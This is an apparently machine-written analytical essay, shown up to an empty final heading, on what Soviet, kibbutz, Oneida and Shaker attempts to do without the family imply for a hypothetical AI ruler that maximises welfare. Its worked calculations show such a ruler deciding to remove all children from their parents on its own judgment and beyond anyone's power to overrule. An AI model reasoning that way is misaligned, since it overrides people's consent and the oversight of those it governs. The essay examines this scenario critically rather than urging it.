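# What planned attempts to abolish families and associations teach about benevolent AI rulers

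## What would it mean for a benevolent AI ruler to abolish families or associations?

Families, churches, unions and clubs stand between individuals and the state. Some reformers have concluded that one of these institutions does more harm than good, and a few have tried to build a society without it. An AI ruler that sincerely wanted to make people better off could reach the same conclusion, and it might be far more able to act on it.

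Suppose such a system governs a country and finds that differences in upbringing at home explain much of the inequality among adults, and that most child abuse happens within families. It proposes to raise all children, from birth, in public homes with trained staff, good food and plenty of attention. Parents may visit in the afternoons. The system has accounted for the grief this will cause parents and children, and still expects people to be better off overall. It has no hidden motive, and its calculations may be right.

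A benevolent AI ruler could use real evidence of harm to children to argue for abolishing families. *Paths to a world without families* (Cockburn, 2024) cites a UNICEF estimate that parents and other caregivers regularly subject close to 300 million children aged two to four, about three quarters of that age group worldwide, to violent discipline. This category includes psychological aggression as well as physical punishment.

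The historian Wendy Goldman, in *The origins of the Bolshevik vision*, describes Soviet thinkers who wanted much the same thing. Alexander Goikhbarg, who wrote the Soviet Family Code of 1918, expected the state to raise children far better than loving but ignorant parents could. In 1921 an educator named V. Diushen drew up plans for children's towns, each with 800 to 1,000 inhabitants aged 3 to 18. The children would live in houses divided by age and sex and headed by specially qualified teachers, and a council of children, teachers and technical staff would govern each town. Diushen also planned outings to visit families, so that the children could see how badly other people lived.

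### Three terms

An *intermediate institution* is a body that stands between the individual and the state, such as a family, clan, church, union or club. The idea owes much to Peter Berger and Richard John Neuhaus, whose book *To Empower People* (1977) called these bodies "mediating institutions". As Wilfred McClay recounts in First Things' *Mediating Institutions*, they gave priority to the neighbourhood, the family, the church and the voluntary association, and they wanted governments to work through such bodies instead of replacing them. They did not want to dismantle the welfare state. They left most schools off their list because, they argued, parents have little power over a school that the law compels their children to attend. So in their view, a body can be small, local and close to family life and still count as part of the state. The public homes in the example would count as part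 of the state too.

An *AI ruler* is an AI system whose decisions bind a whole society and which no other body can routinely overrule. A system that advises ministers is not an AI ruler, and neither is one that runs the tax office while courts can reverse its decisions. A system that people could switch off only in an extreme emergency would still be an AI ruler, because no one could overrule it in ordinary times.

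No such ruler exists, but people now discuss the possibility outside fiction. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested, while stressing his uncertainty, that AI systems might one day distribute resources to people according to what the systems think it makes sense to reward. The computer scientist Boaz Barak replies in *All Watched Over* (2026) that this would make the AI a parent and humans its children, and that such a parent would be rather close to a benevolent dictator. Barak thinks no single entity should be in charge, however good its character. Bentham's Bulldog is more open to something like AI rule, and argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) for a "handoff", the deliberate transfer of most of a society's high-stakes decisions to AI systems. None of them proposes abolishing families, but they disagree about whether an AI should ever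 be in a position to do so.

A *welfare maximiser* is an agent that ranks policies only by the total well-being it expects from them. If U₁ stands for the first person's well-being, U₂ for the second's and so on, then total welfare is the sum

W = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

and the maximiser picks the policy with the highest expected W. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), a paper on finding rules for groups of AI agents, sets this formula beside a rival associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which W is the well-being of whoever is worst off. The choice between the two formulas is a value judgment, and no amount of data settles it.

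Whether a benevolent ruler abolishes families can depend on whether it maximises total well-being or the well-being of the worst-off child. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three children would have well-being of 9, 9 and 3 if raised at home, and 7, 7 and 6 in public homes. The totals are 21 and 20, so a ruler that maximises the total leaves the families alone. A ruler that considers only the worst-off child compares 3 with 6 and moves the children to public homes. If the third child's well-being at home were 1 instead of 3, the total at home would fall to 19, and the first ruler would also choose public homes.

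This example leaves out the parents. If it included them, a welfare maximiser would count their distress, which large enough gains elsewhere could outweigh, but it would give no weight to their right to refuse. A benevolent ruler need not be a welfare maximiser, since it might also care about consent, promises, or who has the standing to decide. The welfare maximiser is the case to worry about because its goal gives it no reason to protect an intermediate institution beyond the good that the institution does.

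### Four different acts

People use "abolish the family" to mean several different acts, and an objection to one may not apply to another. The evening meal is a small part of family life, so it makes a simple example of how these acts differ.

A government could forbid households to cook. Inspectors would remove the stoves, and everyone would eat in a public canteen or pay a fine. This is *abolition* by the state, which uses law or force to end a whole type of institution, or in this case one part of it. It binds people who never agreed to it. A law that closed every union branch in the country and made it a crime to open another would abolish an association in the same way.

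A community can also agree on a rule that ends an institution among its own members. This is still abolition, but the members' consent makes it different enough to need a separate word, *renunciation*. One example is the kibbutz, a kind of Israeli rural community that held its property in common. Members ate together in a dining hall several times a day. Carmon and Palgi (2012), in *Kibbutz*, report that in the 1950s members argued bitterly over couples who owned tea-kettles, because people who could make tea in their own rooms might spend less time with everybody else. Adults who could not live with such rules were free to leave, but children had not agreed to them and could choose whether to become members only when they reached maturity.

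*Substitution* means weakening an institution by supplying its services another way, without forbidding it. In *Communism and the Family*, the Bolshevik leader Alexandra Kollontai (1920) promised working women public restaurants in place of their kitchens and central laundries in place of the washtub. She pointed out that shops had already taken over much of housewives' earlier work. Hardly anyone in the cities still made candles or knitted stockings, though no law forbade it. She also assured mothers that the communists had no plan to take their children or destroy the family by force. She expected the family to fade because people would no longer need it. Substitution can also weaken associations without anyone intending it. *The Rise of Special Interests and the Decline of Mediating Institutions*, an opinion piece in Law & Liberty, argues that citizens have less reason to join associations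 when a large state already provides much of what members used to get from them.

An *override* sets aside one decision of a family or group while the institution itself continues. A court might order the parents of an undernourished child to follow a doctor's diet, but the parents would still decide nearly everything else. A court might also override an association by hearing a minister's employment complaint when the church wanted to settle it through its own procedure. The Obama administration argued that courts should be open to such complaints, and the piece in Law & Liberty objects that rules of this sort keep a church from maintaining a distinctive culture. The objection has some weight. A ruler that constantly overrode a family's decisions would leave it a family in name only, and there is no sharp line between many overrides and abolition.

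The AI ruler's plan for public homes could take most of these forms. If every child must live in one, the plan is abolition by the state. If the ruler builds excellent free homes and lets parents choose whether to use them, it is substitution. If the ruler takes only the children it has found to be in danger, it overrides particular parents but keeps the family as an institution, roughly as child protection services do now. The only form the plan can't take is renunciation, because only the members of a community can renounce something on their own behalf.

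### The historical cases

Four attempts to do without the family, or without large parts of it, supply much of the evidence.

The largest planned attempt to abolish the family was the Soviet one. The family code of October 1918 gave women the right to divorce without their husbands' consent, and its author expected marriage to become obsolete eventually. The period ended with a decree of 27 June 1936, *Protection of Motherhood* (1936), which prohibited abortion and changed the law on divorce. Goldman writes in *Recasting the vision* that Soviet jurists gave up the doctrine that the family would wither away in the same year.

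The kibbutzim raised their children collectively. Children lived in a children's house from their first days, and parents could usually spend up to two hours with them in the late afternoon. The children also spent the night there, away from their parents, a practice called *communal sleeping*. Members adopted this system and later ended it themselves. At Baram, the last kibbutz to keep it, members voted to stop after what JTA, a Jewish news agency, called a stormy debate, then waited more than a year while they enlarged the parents' homes to make room for 80 children.

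The other two cases are American religious communes. At Oneida, in New York State, the followers of the preacher John Humphrey Noyes practised "complex marriage", in which every adult man counted as married to every adult woman and the community discouraged exclusive attachments. According to *Oneida Community Mansion House*, a history of the commune's buildings, infants stayed with their mothers for a year or more, and children from about two to twelve lived in a separate building under nurses and teachers. The Shakers gave up sex and marriage altogether. Ann Lee brought the sect from England to America in 1774. The National Park Service's *Travel American Shaker Communities* counts 19 communities that its members founded there. They had no children of their own but often raised orphans, according to Smithsonian magazine.

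Sources disagree about how many members Oneida and the Shakers had. The history of the Oneida buildings puts Oneida's membership at 306 in 1878, while World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Oneida Community Timeline* puts it at about 200 in the late 1870s. PBS's *The Shakers* gives nearly 6,000 Shakers before the Civil War, and other estimates are lower. WBUR's *With new member in Maine, the number of Shakers in the U.S* (2025) reported that a recent arrival had brought the total to three.

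| Case | Who decided | Could members leave? | How many people | How long | Which act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet family policy | The Bolshevik government, by national law | Spouses could leave a marriage; nobody could opt out of the policy while living in the country | The whole population | 1918 to 1936 | Mainly substitution, backed by changes in the law |
| Kibbutzim | The members, in each kibbutz's general assembly | Yes, with a small grant | About 5% of Israelis in 1950, by Carmon and Palgi's figures | First kibbutz 1910; last communal sleeping 1997 | Renunciation |
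| Oneida | Noyes and an inner circle, with the members' agreement | Yes; World Religions and Spirituality Project counts more than 150 departures from 1850 to 1879 | 87 in 1849; roughly 200 to 300 in the late 1870s | 1848 to 1881; complex marriage ended in 1879 | Renunciation |
| Shakers | A religious society whose members accepted celibacy | Yes; some people came only for the winter | Several thousand at the peak; three in 2025 | 1774 to the present | Renunciation |

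None of these attempts ended the family across a whole society. The communes and the kibbutzim only ever included a small minority of the people around them. The Soviet government ruled a whole society, but Leon Trotsky, a leader of the revolution, conceded in 1936 that it had "proved impossible to take the old family by storm" (quoted in Cockburn). Nobody has carried out the AI ruler's proposal across a whole country, so any forecast of its effects has to rely on partial versions.

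These attempts abolished different parts of the family, because the term covers several things. Cockburn's list includes a private unit of care, a channel that passes identity and resources from one generation to the next, a unit of biological reproduction, and a household that consumes together. The Shakers gave up reproduction, and Oneida gave up exclusive couples. The kibbutzim kept couples but pooled property and moved children out of their parents' homes, which makes them the closest match to the public homes in the example.

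From here on, *exit* means a member's real ability to leave a group, including the means to live outside it. A bare "yes" in the column on leaving can hide how much members had to give up. The economist Ran Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine that people who left a kibbutz could take their brains with them but not their house or their share of the swimming pool. They still had somewhere to go, whereas under an AI ruler whose decisions bind everyone, a person who objected to the public homes would have no neighbouring town with different rules to move to. The people in the three renunciations had also chosen that life, or their parents had, so they may have borne it better than a random sample of the population would.

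France dissolved its guilds and forbade workers' associations in 1791, and the Soviet government later closed many kinds of independent societies. In both cases the state imposed abolition, without the consent that complicates the evidence from the communes.

The first question is what happened to people when a state or community tried to do without families or associations, and why. The second is what that record implies for the limits on an AI ruler. Answering the first does not settle the second, because it matters why the attempts failed. A ruler with plenty of resources and much better knowledge might avoid failures caused by poverty or ignorance. But it might be just as prone to failures that came from what children need, or from the absence of anyone able to refuse.

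## Why might a ruler who wants the greatest welfare suppress them?

Philosophers since Plato have argued for doing without families or private associations, and few of them wished anybody harm. They have objected that families give people unequal chances, that people who love a few others give them help that strangers need more, that violence in the home stays hidden, and that loyalty to small groups weakens loyalty to the whole community. These objections rest on different premises, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

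### Unequal chances

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that people with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, should have the same prospects whatever their parents' class. But parents differ in money, time and what they teach, so even excellent schools leave children with unequal prospects. "Is the family to be abolished then?" he asked. He thought that equal opportunity, taken alone, tended to support abolition. He didn't call for it, because his theory also required inequalities to benefit the worst off, which made the remaining unfairness less urgent.

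James Fishkin, a political theorist, presented this worry as a trilemma in *Justice, Equal Opportunity, and the Family* (1983). Many people believe that jobs should go to the best qualified, that a child's prospects should not depend on its family, and that parents may raise their children as they see fit. Fishkin argued that any two of these beliefs rule out the third. If employers hire on merit and parents are free to help, the children of well-off parents will gain more qualifications. If parents are free to help and prospects must still be equal, employers will have to pass over better candidates. If employers hire on merit and prospects must be equal, someone has to stop parents from helping, which public homes would do thoroughly.

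A ruler that maximises total welfare doesn't value equality for its own sake, so it would abolish families to equalise upbringing only if it believed that unequal upbringing lowers total welfare. It might believe this because some gifted children of poor parents never become surgeons, or because an extra hour of teaching does more for a child who has had little. This belief is plausible, but it supports spending more on those children at least as well as it supports taking all children from their parents.

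I think the best reply comes from Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift in *Family Values* (2014). They separate what parents do as part of a close relationship, such as reading bedtime stories, from what merely buys an advantage, such as expensive private schooling. Parents and children both have a strong interest in the relationship, so a just society protects bedtime stories even though they make children's chances less equal. That protection doesn't extend to private schooling, so a government could ban elite schools or tax inheritances without interfering with family life.

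This reply leaves a good deal of inequality in place. Swift himself told an Australian radio programme in 2015 that bedtime stories make more difference to life chances than elite schooling does. So the defence has to be that close relationships are worth the inequality they cause, not that the protected activities hardly matter. A welfare maximiser would try to measure whether the relationships are worth it.

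### Affection for a few people

In 1793 the English philosopher William Godwin imagined a fire in which a rescuer has time to save only one of two people. One is Archbishop Fénelon, who is about to write a celebrated book, and the other is a chambermaid who turns out to be the rescuer's mother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* explains that Godwin would save the archbishop because that would do more good.

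To move from the fire to abolishing the family, a ruler must also believe that parents devote a great deal of effort to children who need it less than other children do, and that without families the same effort would go to those who need it more.

Critics have mostly attacked the last step. The clergyman Samuel Parr argued in a sermon against Godwin that people's strongest and most lasting passions are for those close to them, and that morality should not demand what people cannot give. Godwin later accepted some of this and, as Thomas records in *William Godwin*, listed the "unqualified condemnation of the private affections" among his book's errors. He kept his principle of impartial justice but decided that it was compatible with such affections, which he thought inseparable from human nature. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick went further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia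 of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, he thought that stifling natural affection would leave only "a very feeble counterpoise to self-love", so people who stopped caring especially for their children might care little about anyone else.

Even the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, who is famous for holding that a distant stranger's need counts as much as a neighbour's, defends parental love in *Outsiders* (2004). He accepts a special loyalty if an impartial observer would want people to have it, and he thinks parental love meets that test. Parents would keep favouring their own children, he argues, unless a government supervised them constantly and punished them harshly, and even then it might only make them feel guilty. Children would usually be worse off without this love, because loving parents tend to give better care than paid staff, however kind and skilled. But Singer thinks that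 once parents have met their children's needs and made them feel loved, they aren't justified in satisfying every wish while others go hungry.

*The Special Obligations Objection*, an article on utilitarianism.net, adds an idea from the philosopher Robert Goodin, that parental duty is a share of everyone's general duty to children. On this view, giving each child particular guardians works better than having everybody meddle in every upbringing. If the guardians abuse the child or die, the duty falls back on everyone else. The family therefore has a sort of delegated authority, under an arrangement that includes overriding bad parents.

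The article also describes a case where partiality does waste welfare, which Derek Parfit called the Parent's Dilemma. Two parents who cannot communicate must each choose between giving their own child a small benefit, say 1, and giving the other's child a larger one, say 3. Whatever the other parent does, each parent's own child gets 1 more if they choose the small benefit. So two devoted parents leave both children with 1 when both could have had 3. A government can fix this without requiring the parents to love their children any less, by taxing both families to pay for a school that neither would fund alone.

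This utilitarian defence is strong for people as they are, but it depends on facts that might change. *The Special Obligations Objection* admits that making people fully impartial could be better in some imaginable situations, provided it did them no psychological damage. A ruler who could supply substitutes as devoted as parents would have less reason to let parents raise their children. Singer's test also does not protect associations in general. He rejects loyalty to one's own race because it has led to terrible crimes and because societies have managed to reduce it. A ruler using his test would have to examine each clan, church and club separately, and some would fail.

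### Violence in the home

The violent discipline in UNICEF's estimate is only part of the harm. In November 2025 the World Health Organization estimated that 316 million women, about 11% of those aged 15 or over, had experienced physical or sexual violence from an intimate partner in the previous year. The United Nations estimated that partners or relatives killed about 50,000 women and girls in 2024.

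In *Abolish the Family* (2022), Sophie Lewis claims that most rape and most murder happen within the family, but gives no figures. Her claim about murder is true for female victims but not for victims overall. The UN estimates that partners and relatives commit about 60% of killings of women and girls but only about 11% of killings of men, and that men make up roughly four fifths of victims. The family's share of all killings is therefore about one fifth, which is still large.

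The argument has to compare the harm children suffer in families with the harm they would suffer in public homes, because they would still live with somebody. Ireland's Commission to Inquire into Child Abuse concluded in 2009 that sexual abuse had been endemic in the institutions where the state had placed boys. Singer cites evidence that children face more abuse from carers who are not their biological parents, though this may apply more to stepfamilies than to trained staff. A ruler with better supervision might run much safer homes, but it would need to show this before counting every injury in the family as one that public homes would prevent.

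Partner violence is also weak evidence for raising children elsewhere, since the adults would still live together. A woman with a violent husband needs somewhere to go and money to live on. Providing these would make it easier for her to leave without requiring anyone else to end their marriage.

### What family abolitionists want today

Lewis would not want the AI ruler's public homes. She uses "the family" to mean society's practice of leaving care to private households, and she objects that this asks too much of too few people. She denies that abolition means forcibly separating anyone, and she thinks most abolitionists love their families. She wants children to have more people to turn to, and she thinks nobody should go without food, shelter or care because they don't work. She also calls the family a state institution, which is almost the opposite of Berger and Neuhaus's view.

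In *Communizing Care*, M. E. O'Brien sketches what might replace the family. After a revolution, people would live in communes of about 200, small enough for everyone to speak in an assembly. They would share canteens, laundries and childcare, but could keep private bedrooms and form small households within the commune. Parents could raise the children they bore. O'Brien accepts research showing that young children need consistent attention from a few adults, and criticises earlier abolitionists who wanted to prohibit the bond between mother and infant. A child who found home intolerable could move to another household nearby, and a parent who could not cope could step back.

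In the terms used here, O'Brien's proposal is mostly renunciation and substitution, since O'Brien expects many families to dissolve themselves once a commune offers them a better life. O'Brien is less clear about what would happen to those who refuse. Property owners, abusive patriarchs and others attached to the traditional household "would need to be challenged" through political struggle. O'Brien also believes that a return of the nuclear family would help to bring back the state, which gives the commune a motive to discourage such families. But O'Brien wants to abolish the state as well as the family, so it would be misleading to picture a central ruler assigning children to nurseries.

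### Divided loyalty

In Book V of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes that the guardians, who rule and defend the city, should have partners and children in common. Nurses would take the newborns to a separate quarter, and no parent would know their own child. Socrates intends this to benefit the city, which he thinks does best when its citizens say "mine" about the same things, much as a whole body feels the pain of one finger. The rulers would also deceive the guardians by rigging the lottery that decides who has children together, so that the disappointed would blame luck.

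Thomas Hobbes and Jean-Jacques Rousseau were more worried about associations. In *Leviathan* (1651) Hobbes compared an excess of corporations to "worms in the entrails of a natural man", since each was a small commonwealth inside the larger one and might oppose it. He accepted bodies that had the sovereign's permission. Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that citizens voting on the common good should judge for themselves, and that members of a faction tend to vote for the faction instead. He preferred a state with no associations within it, but if there had to be some, he wanted many, so that none could dominate.

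A ruler who wants the greatest welfare does not value unity for its own sake, so it would suppress families and associations only if it found that they block policies that make people better off. Sometimes they do. But they also block policies that the ruler wrongly believes would help, and it will not recognise those mistakes at the time. If it counts only the good policies it has lost, it will overstate the case for suppressing these groups.

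Aristotle answered Plato in Book II of the *Politics*. He argued that people take least care of what they share with the most others, because each expects someone else to see to it. If every boy is the son of a thousand citizens, all of them will neglect him. Aristotle compared affection spread so widely to a little sweet wine in a great deal of water, and thought it better to be somebody's real cousin than a son in Plato's sense. He added that violence would get worse, because people who don't know who their relatives are will be readier to assault them.

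Aristotle had no data for his claim that care worsens as more people share the responsibility, but it can be tested. Researchers could compare children who have the same food, schooling and number of staff, but who differ in whether two or three adults look after them for years or a large and changing group does. They could record how quickly someone comes when an infant cries, who notices an illness, and how many infants are rated as securely attached, which means that they seek and accept comfort from a caregiver after a brief separation. If Aristotle was right, the children with many carers will receive worse care even when the same amount of money is spent on them.

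Such a test should distinguish adding carers from removing parents, since the two changes often come together. Plato does both. O'Brien's commune adds nearly 200 neighbours but lets children keep the few adults who are particularly their own, so Aristotle's objection has much less force against it.

### A calculation that flips

Suppose, in an invented example, that a ruler scores the well-being of a town's 100 children from 0 to 100. Ninety live in good family homes and score 70, and ten live in harmful family homes and score 20. In public homes, every child would score 68.

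Left at home: 90 × 70 + 10 × 20 = 6,500

Public homes: 100 × 68 = 6,800

Public rearing scores 300 points higher on these measured benefits. Let *c* be the unmeasured harm, in points, for each child moved. It includes what the child loses by having no parent of its own, the parents' grief, and the guilt and policing that Singer expects. The total for public homes becomes 6,800 − 100*c*, so the ruler abolishes the family only if it puts *c* below 3, where the total exceeds 6,500. The ruler could easily misjudge *c* by 3 points, because nobody has measured it.

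The ruler could also move only the ten children in harmful homes. That is an override, and it gives 90 × 70 + 10 × 68 − 10*c*, or 6,980 − 10*c*.

| Policy | *c* = 0 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all children at home | 6,500 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Move all to public homes | 6,800 | 6,600 | 6,300 |
| Move only the ten in harmful homes | 6,980 | 6,960 | 6,930 |

Moving only the ten is better than moving everyone, whatever the value of *c*, and better than leaving everyone at home as long as *c* is below 48. This depends on finding the right ten. If the ruler misses five of them and takes five children from good homes by mistake, the total drops to 6,730 − 10*c*, and moving everyone is better if *c* is below about 0.8. So poor information about families can count in favour of abolition, but only if breaking them up does almost no harm.

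Leaving children with their families can also do unmeasured harm, such as abuse that nobody reports, and this would lower *c* or even make it negative. Uncertainty about *c* doesn't necessarily protect families either. Suppose the ruler must move all the children or none, and thinks there is an 80% chance that *c* is 0 and a 20% chance that it is 12. The expected value of *c* is 2.4, which is less than 3, so the ruler moves them all and accepts a 20% chance of ending up 900 points worse off. It would make the same choice every time unless its designers had ruled that option out beforehand.

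### Weighting welfare by connection

A dispute in September 2026 was about whether the people building AI systems hold the moral theory behind such sums. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that a large share of people in AI development lean towards utilitarianism. It mainly warns that they would let happy AIs replace humanity, but it also attacks the theory's view of parents. It cites Singer's admiration for Paul Farmer, a doctor who thought that loving his own daughter more than other children was a failure of empathy.

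The essay offers little evidence about the industry, and that evidence doesn't show how an AI would treat a family. It lists friendships, marriages and past ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. It also quotes the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs would be morally superior.

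As an alternative, AI Frontiers recommends Eigenism, a theory of Hendrycks's own. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that an agent *u* should maximise

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ

where *w* is each individual's well-being and *c*, here, is how strongly that individual is connected to the agent. An egoist sets *c* at 1 for itself and 0 for everyone else, and a utilitarian sets it at 1 for all. Hendrycks wants something in between, and measures connection by shared information, with less credit for information that many others hold too. Suppose a mother's identity consists of ten equal pieces. One is a memory that only she and her daughter have, so the daughter gets half the credit for it, which adds 0.05 to the daughter's *c*. Another is a language with a million speakers. It adds one ten-millionth.

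Hendrycks thinks that parents may put their own children first, and that a public official should act as a trustee for a community's shared history and relationships instead of maximising welfare impartially. A planner acting as a trustee would have a reason to keep families beyond their effect on welfare. Families hold memories and habits that nobody else has, and the formula assigns less value to a population of similar people raised in identical nurseries.

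But the planner is still maximising a sum. Hendrycks says the planner can improve society by raising either well-being or connectedness, so a large enough gain in well-being from public homes could outweigh the lost connections. A planner might also break up one set of ties to build another. One variant of the formula treats the destruction of an irreplaceable person as an infinite loss, which would stop a ruler from killing the child but not from moving it to a comfortable nursery.

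Utilitarians object to the weights themselves. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, argues that parents should help their children for the children's sake, not because the children resemble them. If a stranger's child were more like you than your own, under Eigenism you should save the stranger's child. Hendrycks could answer that shared history counts for more than resemblance, and in most families it would. But it would count for less with an estranged son, and many parents would still run into a fire to save him.

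In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter complains that the essay rejects impartiality because it leads to conclusions people dislike, and points out that slave owners would have disliked impartial conclusions too. The commenter also notes that utilitarians can favour human survival, since they may doubt that AIs will have good lives or any well-being at all.

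I think the utilitarians are right that a ruler should not care more about the citizens it knows best. We expect judges to be impartial in court without expecting them to treat their own children like strangers. A ruler could likewise count everyone's welfare equally and still leave parents free to favour their own children. But if its only reason for allowing this is that it produces the most total welfare, it will stop allowing it when restricting parents would produce more.

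## What happened when the Soviet state expected the family to wither away?

The Bolsheviks expected the family to fade without a ban, once public services did the family's work better. They controlled a whole country's laws and budget, so their attempt is the fullest test so far of whether a government can make families unnecessary.

### The theory

The Bolsheviks took their history of the family from Friedrich Engels's *The Origin of the Family, Private Property and the State* (1884). As Goldman summarises it in *The origins of the Bolshevik vision*, early peoples lived in communal households where women had authority. Men overturned this once they had herds and slaves to leave to their own children. They required wives to be faithful to be sure who those children were, and housekeeping became a private service to the husband. Capitalism then sent women out to earn wages while leaving them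 the housework. Engels expected socialism to turn housekeeping into a public industry, after which couples would stay together only while they loved each other. Anthropologists have since rejected much of this prehistory, but the Bolsheviks' practical argument doesn't depend on it.

The argument was that urban families no longer produced much, and that public services could take over the housework they still did. The economist Evgeny Preobrazhenskii wanted a "great public cauldron" to replace the household pot. He wrote that the aim was to free both sexes from housework, not to divide it fairly between them.

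E. O. Kabo, an economist who studied working-class families in the 1920s, pointed out that a family also pools its income. Only some members earn wages, but everyone in the household, including babies, invalids and grandparents, lives at about the same standard. A canteen can replace home cooking, but someone still has to pay for the meals of people who earn nothing. A state that wanted to make families unnecessary would also have to support these people, and Kabo thought the family did this most efficiently.

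### Five laws

| Law | Marriage | Divorce | Children and abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 code | Only civil marriage valid | At the request of either spouse | Equal rights for children born outside marriage; no adoption |
| 1920 decree | No change | No change | Abortion legal and free in state hospitals |
| 1926 code | Living together as a couple had the same standing as registered marriage | One spouse could register it without the other's knowledge | Adoption legal again |
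| 1936 decree | No change | Both spouses had to attend; fees rose with each divorce | Abortion a crime, with medical exceptions; bonuses for large families |
| 1944 edict | Only registered marriage valid | Courts could refuse it | Unmarried mothers could no longer claim support from the father, but could receive a state allowance |

The 1918 code left families responsible for much of their members' care until the new services arrived. It required parents to house and maintain their children, and grown children to maintain needy parents who couldn't work (*Original Family Law of the RSFSR*, 1918, Seventeen Moments in Soviet History). Parents were excused from maintaining a child only while the public authorities were doing so. The ban on adoption, however, limited the family's role. Its supporters believed that the state would be a better guardian than a private household, and they feared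 that peasants would adopt children to get unpaid farmhands.

Legal abortion was not part of the Soviet vision of the family withering away. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Decree on Abortion* (1920), the government considered abortion harmful but thought punishment had only driven women to dangerous secret operations. It expected demand to fall as mothers got more help.

The 1926 code, which came into force in January 1927, was partly meant to protect women whose partners had never registered a marriage. The encyclopedia article *Family Code of 1926* explains that it also made property jointly owned, so that a housewife would leave a marriage with a share of it. But the code also made leaving much easier for husbands.

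### What the state provided

During the civil war, public canteens spread quickly. In *Law and life collide*, Goldman reports that they served close to a million people in Petrograd by January 1920, and that food stations in Moscow fed 93% of the population by 1921. People went because the shops were bare and because many received meals instead of wages. They queued in dirty halls for small helpings of often spoiled food. Some Bolsheviks still took the canteens' spread as proof that the private kitchen was finished.

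In 1921 the government restored money wages and private trade under the New Economic Policy, and the canteens began to close. Many people were glad to eat at home again, but many women were not, because they now had to do the shopping and cooking. Studies of how workers spent their day found that women in factories did about five hours of housework after their shifts, while men did about two. At a national women's congress in 1927, delegates asked for the canteens back.

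Childcare followed the same course. The number of factory and district creches grew from 14 in 1917 to 914 in 1922, then fell to 447 within a year as the government cut spending. By 1926–27 the state's preschools, including those that opened only for the harvest, had room for about 150,000 of 10 million children, or 1.5%.

Women also lost their jobs. About four million soldiers came home after the civil war, and managers often gave them work that women had been doing. The number of women registered as unemployed rose from about 61,000 at the end of 1921 to 370,000 in October 1927, and these figures left out most women who had never had a paid job. Paid maternity leave and a ban on night work, both meant to protect women, made them more expensive to employ, so managers dismissed them first. In 1924 a trade union congress voted to let women work at night again. A delegate from Rostov argued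 that less protection was better if it allowed a woman to earn "a crust of bread".

### Who paid for easy divorce

By 1926 the European part of the Soviet Union had 1.6 divorces a year for every 1,000 people. That was nearly three times the rate in Germany and 26 times the rate in England and Wales, but only slightly above the American rate of 1.5. War, famine and migration had already separated many couples, so the law was not the only cause. But the rate jumped to 2.7 in 1927, the first year of the new code, and it rose in towns across the country. The code must explain much of that jump, although some of the new divorces probably recorded earlier separations.

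Moscow registered 741 divorces for every 1,000 marriages in 1927. This ratio compares divorces and weddings in the same year, and most of the divorcing couples had married earlier, so it can't establish Goldman's conclusion that three quarters of marriages there ended in divorce.

A typical Moscow budget from 1924, which Goldman uses as an example, shows what a divorce could do to a household. The husband earned 82 roubles a month, and a working wife or teenager brought the total to 125. The family of three spent 107. If the husband left, a court would probably order him to pay a third of his wages:

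82 ÷ 3 ≈ 27 roubles

The husband's 27 roubles and the wife's own 43 gave her 70, and she and one child needed about 72. She could almost manage if she had a job and he paid. A wife without a job would have had only the 27 roubles.

Men who owed support very often didn't pay it. Moscow courts heard 2,662 claims for support in 1923 and 9,329 in 1925, and bailiffs found only about half the men on their lists. One man changed jobs so often that his passport had no room for another employer's stamp. Many of those who pleaded poverty were telling the truth, because an ordinary wage could not support two households. The 1926 code let a husband register a divorce on his own. If the record did not mention support, his wife had to start a separate court case to get any, which added a delay.

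Some women sold sex to survive. Duboshinskii studied 601 prostitutes in Moscow in 1924 and found that 51% had turned to prostitution out of need. Of 340 women he asked about leaving prostitution, 84% had tried to leave but could not find other work. Wages and unemployment contributed more to this than divorce law did, but women whose husbands had left were especially at risk.

The law did help many people. A wife could leave a violent husband without proving anything to a church court, and a child born outside marriage had a legal claim on its father. In a survey of 300 Moscow support cases from 1925, unmarried women who had lived with their partners for over a year almost always won. Judges cared more about feeding the child than about identifying the right man. One servant had slept with three labourers who shared her dormitory, and named one of them as the father. He blamed the other two,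 and the judge ordered each of the three men to pay her 3 roubles a month until the child was 18.

The Soviet codes gave women the legal half of exit, the right to leave a marriage, but many had no wage, creche place or room of their own to go to. Husbands usually had a wage, so divorce caused them much less hardship than it caused their wives and children. The delegates of 1927 sensibly responded by asking for jobs, training and creches rather than asking the government to make women stay married.

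### Why peasants resisted

In 1926 more than four fifths of the population lived in the countryside, where the theory had never fitted well. Kollontai (1921) accepted that where capitalism was weakly developed, the peasant family was still an economic unit. Its members jointly owned a house, animals and tools, and worked the land together. No public service could replace the farm, even if a public canteen might replace the kitchen.

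Divorce therefore threatened people other than the couple. If a son's wife left with her share, his parents and brothers might lose part of the house or a cow. If a court ordered him to support a child, he usually had no wages of his own, so the money or grain came out of the household's shared property. Recognising unregistered couples seemed to expose every household to claims that nobody had foreseen. According to *Soviet Family Law* (Mishina 2017), peasants strongly opposed the drafts of the 1926 code on these grounds, arguing that unregistered marriage undermined the farming household. Men also had an interest in keeping their authority over their wives, which the new law weakened.

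Courts struggled to turn a share in a farm into an income. One father paid 36 pounds of flour a month for his child, which was somewhat useful in the village. When the mother went to the city to look for work, she asked for 25 roubles instead, and he told the court he didn't have the money.

Not all peasants resisted. Poor village women brought many of the support cases, and even the rural divorce rate was higher than the national rate in other European countries. But the rural rate was only about a third of the rate in large Soviet cities. This roughly fits Kollontai's own theory, since families lasted better where they still produced things.

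### The return of adoption

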